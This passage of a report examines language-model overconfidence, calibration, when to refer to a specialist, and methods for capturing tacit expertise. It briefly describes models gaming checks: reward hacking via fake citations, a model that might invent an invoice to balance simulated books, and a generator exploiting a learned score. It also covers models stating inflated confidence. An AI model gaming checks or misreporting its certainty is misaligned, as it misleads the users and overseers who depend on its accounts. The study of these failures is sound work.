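The doctor's Brier score is 0.088, the average of 0.25 for each of the 200 patients at 50% and 0.0475 for each of the 800 at 5%. The model's score is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120.

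The first three forecasts are all perfectly calibrated, so missing knowledge by itself reduces a model's discrimination but need not make it overconfident. Overconfident forecasts like the one in the last row must have another cause.

### Why models are too sure

One possible cause of poor calibration is selective writing. Suppose 140 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are ill, and its doctors write up half of the ill patients but only a tenth of the well ones. The text then describes 70 ill patients and 86 well ones, so 45% of the patients in it are ill. A model that learned this rate and gave it for everyone would be calibrated to the text but not to the clinic. Its Brier score would be 0.216, worse than the 0.140 from always forecasting no chance of illness.

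This example assumes that the model learns rates by counting cases. A real corpus also includes surveys and textbooks that state the true rates, and a user can supply the local rate. Gordon and Van Durme's word counts showed that text misrepresents how often things happen, but not that modern models learn the distorted rates. Nobody seems to have measured how much of models' overconfidence comes from selective writing.

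A better-documented cause is the way developers train and grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining tends to leave a model calibrated to its corpus. If the model gave too much probability to the outputs it rated most likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training penalty, so training should correct the error. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this argument. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards good answers) and less so afterwards.

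A calibrated model can still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof applies to facts that follow no pattern, so it has little bearing on professional judgement, which often follows patterns.

Post-training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so training for high scores teaches the model to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same of four widely used benchmarks. Human raters may add to the problem.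 According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings inherit this preference.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both incapacity and incentive as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Their argument also explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it is weaker at explaining why the model then claims 95% confidence, because a test that grades only the answer doesn't penalize a model for adding that it is 30% sure. Raters' preference for confident answers fits this overconfidence better.

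*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they must have some signal of their own uncertainty. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) is therefore too strong in arguing that rewarding abstention cannot work because a model has no means of detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer.

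Wang and colleagues found that such training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. Before training, three small open models nearly always claimed high confidence, whether right or wrong, and gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Rewarding one of these models for accurate confidence lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model had hardly ever produced low numbers, so the training had few chances to reward them. When they trained the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels before rewarding it, both measures improved.

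The objection is stronger for unwritten expertise. A model may detect its uncertainty about a birthday because its training text contains many birthdays, which show what sort of fact is missing. If that text never mentions a bedside cue, nothing in the question suggests that anything is missing. Kalai and colleagues accept that their framework leaves out errors that depend on information outside the prompt.

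The tone of professional writing may also contribute to models' overconfidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models typically state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five, and suggests that they may be imitating people. Experts also rarely say what they leave out, so a model trained on accounts like the trauma surgeons', which omit most of the decisions, would learn to write accounts that sound just as complete.

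However, some professional writing is full of doubt, such as when doctors write "possible pneumonia". Du and colleagues found that models often fail to preserve this doubt, so the tone of the corpus can't fully explain their overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in an answer presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was correctly close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's, but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. The tone of the corpus can't easily explain this difference, which probably comes from the chat format that models learn in post-training.

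Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people. This pattern may need no special cause, since it appears whenever confidence falls much less than accuracy as questions get harder. A model is therefore likely to overstate its confidence most where it knows least, such as on questions that depend on unwritten expertise.

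### Evidence by field

Medicine has the most evidence. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, made by rewording 655 questions from licensing exams. Each model's average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers, and four models were slightly more confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o had the largest gap, averaging 64% confidence when right and 59% when wrong.

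Few clinicians could use a five-point difference. Not every model was overconfident, however. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with a stated confidence of only 63%, while Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was right 46% of the time with a stated confidence of 76%. GPT-4o's main problem was that its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect of a model that lacks knowledge but has not learned to overstate its confidence. Exam questions mostly test explicit knowledge, though, so these results don't measure missing bedside expertise.

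Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, came closer to testing what happens when information is missing. They gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly with a stated confidence of 80.9% and an expected calibration error of 0.04. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly with a stated confidence of 90.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered half correctly with a stated confidence of 98.7%. Warning the models that the case details might be incomplete made little difference to these results.

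Tahermazandarani and colleagues then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time and GPT-4o 38.2%. However, GPT-5's confidence fell to 69.1%, and it gave wrong answers with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

The case descriptions were unchanged, so they still gave enough information to see that none of the remaining options was right. The test is harsh, though, since a candidate could understandably pick the closest one. GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points, which shows that it detected a problem, but that is a small drop when the chance of being right has fallen to zero.

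Results from other medical and technical work are mixed. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between stated certainty and accuracy was at most 0.124, and Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) asked models to mark students' work, including chemistry answers. A version of the open model Qwen3 that reasons before answering marked 77.5% of the chemistry answers correctly, with an ECE of 0.142, while the version that answers directly marked 71.7% correctly, with an ECE of 0.197. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had a better average ECE of 0.100 across three sets of student work, but its AUROC was only 0.668, which means its confidence would be higher for a randomly chosen right mark than for a wrong one about two times in three.

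Languages with little written text may offer a parallel with thinly documented trades. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points, compared with 43 points for confidence measured from token probabilities. In English the two kinds of confidence were about equally well calibrated. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore be least reliable on subjects with the least training text. But thinly documented trades differ from these languages in many ways, so this idea still needs to be tested on them.

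### Whether newer models have improved

The best models of 2026 are better calibrated than those in most of these studies. On a life-expectancy task, the reasoning models Michael and colleagues tested had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the ordinary chat models. The researchers took the true probabilities for that task from US government life tables.

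ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private questions with four options each. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and claiming 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newer models, so a recent release date is no guarantee.

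A quarter of the questions asked for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models recognised these questions and gave their confidence as about 25%. This is encouraging, because the colour of a kiosk is a good example of something nobody wrote down. But it is obvious in these questions that information is missing, whereas a note about a feverish child looks complete even if the doctor left out the most worrying sign.

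Models have also become more willing to decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The questions changed in October 2026, but the new set is harder for most models, so easier questions don't explain the improvement.

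The models reach these scores in very different ways. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered about 36%.

These tests cover written facts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. McCoy found that models were overconfident on script concordance tests, but those models date from 2025 or earlier. So nobody has published evidence that the models of late 2026 express less confidence when their professional judgement is likely to be wrong.

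### When to ask a specialist

Good calibration helps only if a model's confidence affects what someone does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes its behaviour. A user can decide when to act on the model's answer by weighing the harm an error would do against the effort of asking a person.

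Suppose an error wastes 10 hours and asking a specialist takes 1 hour. If the model is right with probability *p*, relying on it wastes 10 × (1 − *p*) hours on average. That is less than 1 hour only if *p* is above 0.9, so the user should ask the specialist when *p* is lower. For other losses, in any unit, the threshold is 1 − (loss from asking ÷ loss from an error).

Now suppose the model claims to be 95% sure but is right only 80% of the time. The user expects relying on it to cost 0.5 per case, compared with 1 for asking a person. It actually costs 2 per case, twice as much as asking every time.

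Kalai and colleagues propose a way of grading models that amounts to the same rule. A test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and give 1 point for a right answer, minus 9 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Compared with asking the specialist, the user also gains 1 by relying on a right answer and loses 9 by relying on a wrong one, so a model that maximised its score would hand over exactly when the user should want it to.

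Under this rule, a less accurate model can be cheaper if it declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. On the AA-Omniscience questions, putting 100 questions to Gemini 4 Carbon would cost about 80, from roughly 5 errors at 10 each and 36 handovers to a specialist at 1 each. Fable 5.1 would cost about 230, from 22 errors and 10 handovers. Asking the specialist every time would cost 100. The test's questions are deliberately difficult, so these totals don't predict costs in an office.

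The rule assumes the specialist is always right. If the specialist is wrong 5% of the time, each case they handle costs 1.5, and the threshold for relying on the model drops to 85%.

A user saves more if the model's confidence varies with its accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, relying on a wrong answer costs 10, and asking a specialist costs 1. If the model is equally confident in every case, the user should ask the specialist every time, at a total cost of 100. But if it is right on 57 of the 60 cases where it is confident and 23 of the 40 where it isn't, the user can rely on it for the 60 and ask about the 40. That costs 30 for the three errors and 40 for the specialist, or 70 in total.

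In the clinic example, the rule can be used to measure the harm from missing the cue. If missing a serious illness counts as 10 units of harm and referring a patient counts as 1, anyone with a risk above 10% should be referred. A model that gives everyone a 14% risk would refer all 1,000 patients, for a total harm of 1,000. The overconfident model that gives everyone 45% would do the same, so its error does no extra harm here. The doctor who sees the cue refers 200 patients and misses 40 who are ill, for a total harm of 600. If a missed illness counted as only 5, the threshold would be 20%. The 14% model would then send everyone home, for a total harm of 700, while the 45% model would still refer everyone, for a total harm of 1,000.

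### Estimating accuracy from local cases

The rule needs the model's true accuracy on the user's own kind of work. Published scores are a poor substitute, since models overstate their confidence more on hard questions and the user's cases may be harder than the benchmark's. A local sample is more reliable:

1. Draw recent cases at random. Memorable cases would repeat the bias of selective writing.
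2. Give the model what it would have in normal use, and record its answer and stated confidence. Use the same wording each time, because stated confidence is sensitive to how the user asks.
3. Find out which answers were right, preferably from what happened later. Otherwise, ask a specialist who has not seen the model's answer. The specialist must examine the patient or the machine, not just the record.
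4. Group the answers by stated confidence and work out the share that were right in each group. If answers at 95% are right 80% of the time, treat 95% as 80%.

A small sample may not show whether a model meets a 90% accuracy threshold. If the model is right on 45 of 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 79% to 96%, so its true accuracy could be above or below the threshold. If it is right on 190 of 200, the interval is 91% to 97%, which is above the threshold. An unbroken run of 29 correct cases gives a quicker answer, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get that many right in a row less than 5% of the time.

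Asking the specialist about a sample of 200 cases costs 200. If the model turns out to be right 95% of the time, relying on it saves 0.5 per case, so the firm recovers the cost of the sample after another 400 cases. A firm with 30 such cases a year would do better to keep asking the specialist. Each new model version needs a new sample, because it isn't necessarily better calibrated than the last.

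Correcting the numbers in this way fixes calibration but not discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model gives 95% to nearly everything, replacing that with 80% means the user should ask a specialist every time. That is useful to know, but the model then saves the specialist no work.

### Why users without the expertise miss the errors

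Many users hope to do without a sample by reading each answer and catching the mistakes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the user refers the errors they spot to a specialist and raises no false alarms. At the costs above, the user must catch more than 55% of the errors before this costs less than asking the specialist every time.

A specialist reading in their own field may spot a model's mistakes, but a novice probably won't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant. They also note that people without medical training can't easily detect invented clinical facts or wrong doses. Beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial had similar difficulty detecting incorrect DNA sequences.

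When expertise is unwritten, the user and the model often lack the same knowledge. A parent who doesn't know that a silent belly is a late and dangerous sign in a premature baby will not notice that an answer fails to ask about it, because the omission leaves no visible error.

Experience doesn't necessarily teach users when to trust a model. Kahneman and Klein argue that learning sound intuition requires prompt, clear feedback, but a user who follows wrong advice may never find out that it was wrong. Users who can't see a model's errors will tend to conclude that it makes few. Similarly, people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's trading experiment didn't notice that they got worse deals.

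When a decision depends on something only a person on the spot could notice, the user should find out whether anyone has checked for it before considering the model's stated confidence. If nobody has, even a stated confidence of 95% doesn't take it into account, and the user should ask someone who can go and look.

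## Supplying the missing expertise

If the same kind of case goes to a specialist every week, it may be cheaper to give the model what the specialist knows. The six main ways to do this, in rough order of cost, are to write the expertise down, ask experts to choose between options, infer the expertise from what experts did, record the work in more detail, let the model practise in a simulated workplace, and train a robot to do the job.

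### Writing it down

An expert might write a skill file in a day or two, and the model doesn't need retraining. On the SkillsBench tasks, which favoured such files, good ones raised pass rates substantially. But a file contains only what the expert thought to mention, so whoever writes it needs to be questioned in the way cognitive task analysis does.

Software might do some of the questioning. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks employees about a table of company data, revises its description after each answer and decides whom to ask next. The agent recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew everything. However, language models played the employees, and each could state the facts it held. The result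 suggests that an agent can find relational knowledge spread among employees, but the simulations didn't test it with real people, who may be busy, secretive or unable to explain what they know.

Experts can also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. Developers use them to train models on work that no program can check directly. The model writes an answer, a second model marks it against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature article, describes a project in which several hundred contractors wrote requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

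A paediatrician might write a rubric for advising a parent who phones about a feverish toddler. It might give three points for asking whether this illness is unlike earlier ones, give three for asking about drowsiness and breathing, and deduct five for reassuring the parent before asking anything. A model trained on many such rubrics should learn to ask questions like these before offering reassurance.

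But the training rewards only what the paediatrician listed. If rubric writers omit as much as surgeons do when they teach, the model will learn an incomplete checklist. The Remote Labor Index abandoned itemised marking because of such gaps.

Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, ran into a similar limit when it wanted a model to pick out news and financial documents that might matter to its investment decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. The firm then used its own experts and data to fine-tune (train further on a narrow task) a smaller, cheaper model, which was right about 85% of the time. Bridgewater's team concluded that a prompt can convey only the intuition an expert can put into words. This is probably part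 of the explanation, but the firm's data may also have taught the model house preferences that a manager would just tell a new employee.

### Asking experts to choose

Experts who can't explain a preference can usually still express it by choosing between options. Medicinal chemists, who decide which molecules a drug company should make and test, develop such preferences over years. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues collected such preferences from 35 chemists at Novartis. The chemists saw two molecules at a time and picked the one they would rather follow up early in a project. The researchers kept the question vague to capture gut feeling. Over several months the chemists made more than 5,000 choices. If each choice took a minute, that is about 83 hours of work, which would cost $8,300 at $100 an hour.

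The researchers turned the choices into scores in much the same way as chess federations rate players, treating each choice as a game that one molecule won. If molecules *i* and *j* have scores *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, the probability that a chemist prefers *i* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Two molecules with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring molecule's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A small neural network calculates each score from the molecule's structure, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the chemists' choices. The network can then score molecules that no chemist has looked at.

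In earlier studies, chemists who rated molecules or filtered long lists agreed only weakly with one another and with their own past answers. Choosing between pairs gave more consistent answers. In two preliminary rounds, the chemists agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.40 and 0.32) and fairly well with themselves (about 0.6). The network's AUROC for predicting choices it had not trained on rose from 0.60 with 1,000 choices to 0.74 with 5,000. It was still rising at that point, though disagreement among the chemists limits how much higher it could go.

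The scores correlated weakly with standard formulas for properties such as drug-likeness (no correlation was much above 0.4). Choung and colleagues take this to mean that the network learned something the formulas miss. Some of what it learned could be shared prejudice, though, because the study did not check whether the preferred molecules made better drugs. The scores separated approved drugs from computer-generated molecules better than a standard formula did, but the researchers note that this may be largely because the drugs were bigger.

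When a chemist picks one of two molecules, the choice also doesn't record why. *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an essay on AI in chemistry, lists some of the questions an experienced chemist asks, such as whether anyone can make the molecule affordably, how the body will break it down and whether it is new enough to patent. A single click combines the answers to all these questions into one preference. *FRAGMENTA* (2025) calls this kind of feedback coarse and presents a system that clarifies chemists' vague comments before acting on them. *GEMS* (2026) uses no learned score and lets chemists steer the search for new molecules directly.

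Novartis uses the scores to filter large sets of candidate molecules without anyone inspecting each one. Choung and colleagues also published the chemists' choices. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* turned 1,000 of these choices into a test of whether language models share the chemists' preferences.

### Inferring expertise from behaviour

Some experts reveal their judgement in their ordinary work. In the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o read 320 short exchanges in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake in maths. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o then wrote a list of steps for responding to mistakes. The researchers compared this list with a guide that an earlier team had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis.

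Both GPT-4o and people who had never tutored maths used each guide to reply to new mistakes, with roughly 90 people in each group. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies over no guidance | How far novices' replies fell short of experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Guide from expert interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
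| Steps GPT-4o inferred from the 320 conversations | 0.716 | −0.088 |

Replies based on the inferred steps scored higher than those based on the interview guide, by about a quarter of a point for GPT-4o and half a point for the novices, mostly on tone. They were clearly more caring, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either case. The interview guide listed encouragement as only one of about ten options, while the inferred steps began with an instruction to acknowledge the pupil's effort, which is easy to follow. General tips on correcting students, from a college's tutor-training page, scored about as well overall as the inferred steps but led to less useful replies.

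GPT-4o also did the main scoring, which may have biased the scores towards model-written text. It rated its own guided replies above those of the expert teachers it had learned from. Eight experienced tutors checked 40 of the replies, and their rankings matched GPT-4o's well on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The study did not measure whether pupils learned more. It is good evidence that a model can extract a usable habit from records of behaviour, but weak evidence that the habit improves teaching.

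*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied the same approach in a real workplace. A company that sells business software gave some of its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested replies during live chats. The assistant's makers trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents. They hoped to capture habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before offering a fix.

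The study covered 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. Managers mostly decided who got the assistant and when, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

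Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that the best agents' expertise was spreading. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. When a software fault interrupted the suggestions, agents who had been using them still worked faster than they had before getting the assistant. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which individual agents seldom met but which came up often enough in past chats for the system to learn from. On topics with too few past chats, the assistant made no suggestions.

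A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had more mixed results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that customer service agents with an AI assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The agents with the lowest earlier ratings improved most. The top fifth got worse ratings and more repeat contacts, possibly because using the assistant while handling several chats at once distracted them.

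In both the tutoring and the Alibaba studies, manner improved more clearly than substance. The Alibaba agents mostly handled refunds, returns and deliveries under fairly standard procedures, so there may have been little problem-solving expertise to pass on.

### Recording the work

Customer support leaves a written record of almost everything that happens. In most other jobs, somebody has to create one by saving what appears on a screen, recording calls or filming the work. A recording can capture the pause before a negotiator concedes, which a transcript loses.

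Recording can also give a model information that text leaves out. In the clinic whose notes never mention a bedside cue, a model trained only on the notes could do no better than forecast a 14% risk for everyone, however much it trained. Video of the same 1,000 patients, matched with their later outcomes, might let it do better. But the model would have to find the cue among everything else in the video with only 140 ill patients to learn from, so a doctor might still need to mark the moments when something looked wrong.

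Records of failed experiments are useful because journals rarely publish them. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia and colleagues recovered unsuccessful chemical reactions from their laboratory's old notebooks and trained a program on them along with the successes. In new experiments, the program's recommended conditions produced the intended type of compound 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by chemists. The advantage was modest, and the program was a specialised one, not a language model.

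Published tests of whether screen recordings or video improve a language model's professional work seem to be rare. A recording shows what an expert did but not what the expert was paying attention to, and people who know they are on camera may stick to the manual. Experts may therefore have to explain or label the recordings. When Ford's automated quality systems performed poorly, the company rehired veteran engineers. According to The Straits Times, their job was to train the systems rather than replace them.

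### Practising in a simulated workplace

A model can learn from its own attempts at a task, such as coding, when a program can check the result. Simulated workplaces extend this to other jobs. One for accounting might contain a fictional company's emails, invoices and accounting software, along with a program that checks whether the books balance at the end. A model might try the task thousands of times, and training would make the successful approaches more likely. In principle, the model could discover methods that no accountant has put into words.

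The evidence that learning from practice gives models professional expertise is indirect. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen sharply, which is consistent with that explanation, but developers don't disclose enough about training to confirm it.

Many jobs lack even a public test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public benchmarks for AI agents to official lists of occupations and their tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 in the main healthcare group. Mercor supplies tests and training material to AI developers, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap. The map also leaves out the developers' private tests. Still, the pattern is consistent with how hard it is to write automatic checks for nursing or teaching.

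A model that practises against an imperfect check learns to satisfy the check. Choung and colleagues saw this when they used a second program to design molecules that would get the best possible score from their chemist-trained network. They had to stop the program early because it began to produce odd and chemically invalid molecules that scored well. In a workplace simulation, a model might similarly invent an invoice to make the books balance.

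One remedy is to have experts give feedback while a model practices. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) had a program design molecules that a predictor expected to act on a dopamine receptor in the brain. At intervals, the researchers picked designs likely to be informative, and an expert rated how much they agreed with each prediction. The researchers retrained the predictor on the ratings and let the program continue designing. In simulations, this made the predictions more accurate even when the simulated expert was often wrong. The errors grew again between corrections, as the program moved on to unfamiliar molecules.

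The researchers also tried the method with three real chemists, who each judged about 150 molecules. The trial doesn't show whether the chemists' advice led to better drugs, because all three were co-authors of the paper and the researchers used a second predictive program instead of laboratory tests.

### Training robots by demonstration

Somatic knowledge, such as the feel of a part sliding into place, may never appear on a screen. A person can pass it on by steering a robot through the task, either by remote control or by moving its arms. The robot records camera images and the movements of each joint, and a model is trained on these recordings to produce similar movements from similar images, so nobody has to describe the movement. Google DeepMind trained earlier versions of its Gemini Robotics models partly on such demonstrations.

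In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is stronger evidence of physical competence than earlier tests in simulated kitchens and laundry rooms, because it happened in a working factory. At that rate, a robot handling 500 parts in a shift would fail on about 20, so a person would have to be nearby.

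Teaching robots by demonstration has limits for jobs that, unlike packing parts, normally require an apprenticeship, such as surgery or fine machining. An operator who steers a robot remotely may not feel the resistance of the material, and unless the robot has force sensors, its records won't contain that resistance. Demonstrations are slow to collect, since each one takes at least as long as the task. A robot that learns from them also copies the operator's choices without learning why the operator might have chosen differently.

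### The market in expert material

Buying expertise from professionals has become an industry. In November 2026 Mercor, which recruits people to produce training material, raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its value a year earlier. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company now sells to AI laboratories and to large businesses that want to train openly available models on their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers, according to 凤凰网. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese developers.

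Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised that rate for attorneys in October. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) gives $100 an hour or more for specialists. The copywriting work described by 凤凰网 was advertised at $45 an hour or more.

The same article follows Katya, a pseudonymous content marketer who had lost work to ChatGPT and was then hired to help train a chatbot. She first had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. No one told her whose model she was training. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but the project stopped two days after she joined and then ended without warning.

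This market mainly supplies expertise that a person can exercise at a keyboard. A lawyer can mark up a draft contract, but a machinist can't convey the sound of chatter by writing a rubric. Contributors doing anonymous short-term work also have little reason to volunteer what a client hasn't asked for, which is often why relational knowledge stays hidden.

### Consent, ownership and reasons to hold back

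The Novartis chemists opted in with informed consent, and the researchers published their choices without names. A firm that infers expertise from chat logs may not need its employees' consent. Employers generally own what their staff write at work, but employees take their general skill with them when they leave. Training a model on the logs lets the employer keep part of that skill. In the customer-support study, the best agents supplied the chats that counted most in training but gained the least from the assistant. Recordings also raise the question of consent from the patients, callers and clients who appear in them.

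Columnist Sarah O'Connor suggests in The Straits Times that workers who help to train a tool may get one that is useful to them, and perhaps more interesting work and better pay, but may also fear that their employer will then use it to replace them. She compares this with the early twentieth century, when the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches into American factories to write down what workers knew. Managers then used the results to dictate how each job should be done and how long it should take, and strikes broke out in some of the workplaces that introduced Taylor's methods.

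An hourly rate pays experts for their time but not for the risk that sharing their knowledge will reduce their future income. Suppose a specialist's knowledge earns them an extra $20,000 a year, and they expect to work for ten more years. If sharing it carries a 30% chance of losing that extra income, the expected loss is about $60,000, ignoring interest, while a 40-hour week at $100 an hour pays $4,000.

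O'Connor concludes that workers with hard-won tacit knowledge will have more leverage than they expect, because training a specialised model needs their consent and active help. This argument is more convincing for a machinist than for a support agent whose chats are already on the company's servers. Workers' leverage also depends on how many people share the knowledge. If a dozen colleagues know the same trick, the employer needs only one of them to explain it, so withholding it works only if they all do. That gives unions a role, and O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use this leverage.

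Reluctant experts can leave things out without openly refusing, as some of the scientists who knew how to build the TEA laser did. An employer who lacks the expertise probably won't notice. O'Connor expects companies to struggle with this kind of training if their workers don't trust them or don't expect a share of the gains.

### Whether apprenticeship survives

All six methods rely on experts to provide examples or judge the results, and most experts learned their trade by doing junior work. *The training crisis*, a 2026 essay by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes how this happens in law. Junior lawyers acquire judgement by drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in on dozens of negotiations, and having a senior partner tear their work apart and explain why. AI is now taking over much of that work. Roberts and Wilkins argue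 that learning to use AI well takes weeks or months, while developing legal judgement takes years, and that nobody can evaluate a model's output without that judgement.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed US payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They suggest that AI more readily replaces the book-learning that young people bring from college than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. If so, models' lack of tacit knowledge protects senior staff more than beginners, who have not yet acquired much of it.

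Other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, but this removes only part of the effect if struggling firms cut junior posts first.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But hiring of beginners can fall without much change in the average across all ages. Both studies also predate the models of 2026, which can do far more of a junior employee's work.

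The main counter-argument is that AI can also teach. In the customer-support study, new agents using an AI assistant reached a level in two months that had taken others more than six, and they kept some of the improvement when the assistant was unavailable. In the tutoring study, complete beginners given a short list of steps matched the experts' scores on a narrow written task.

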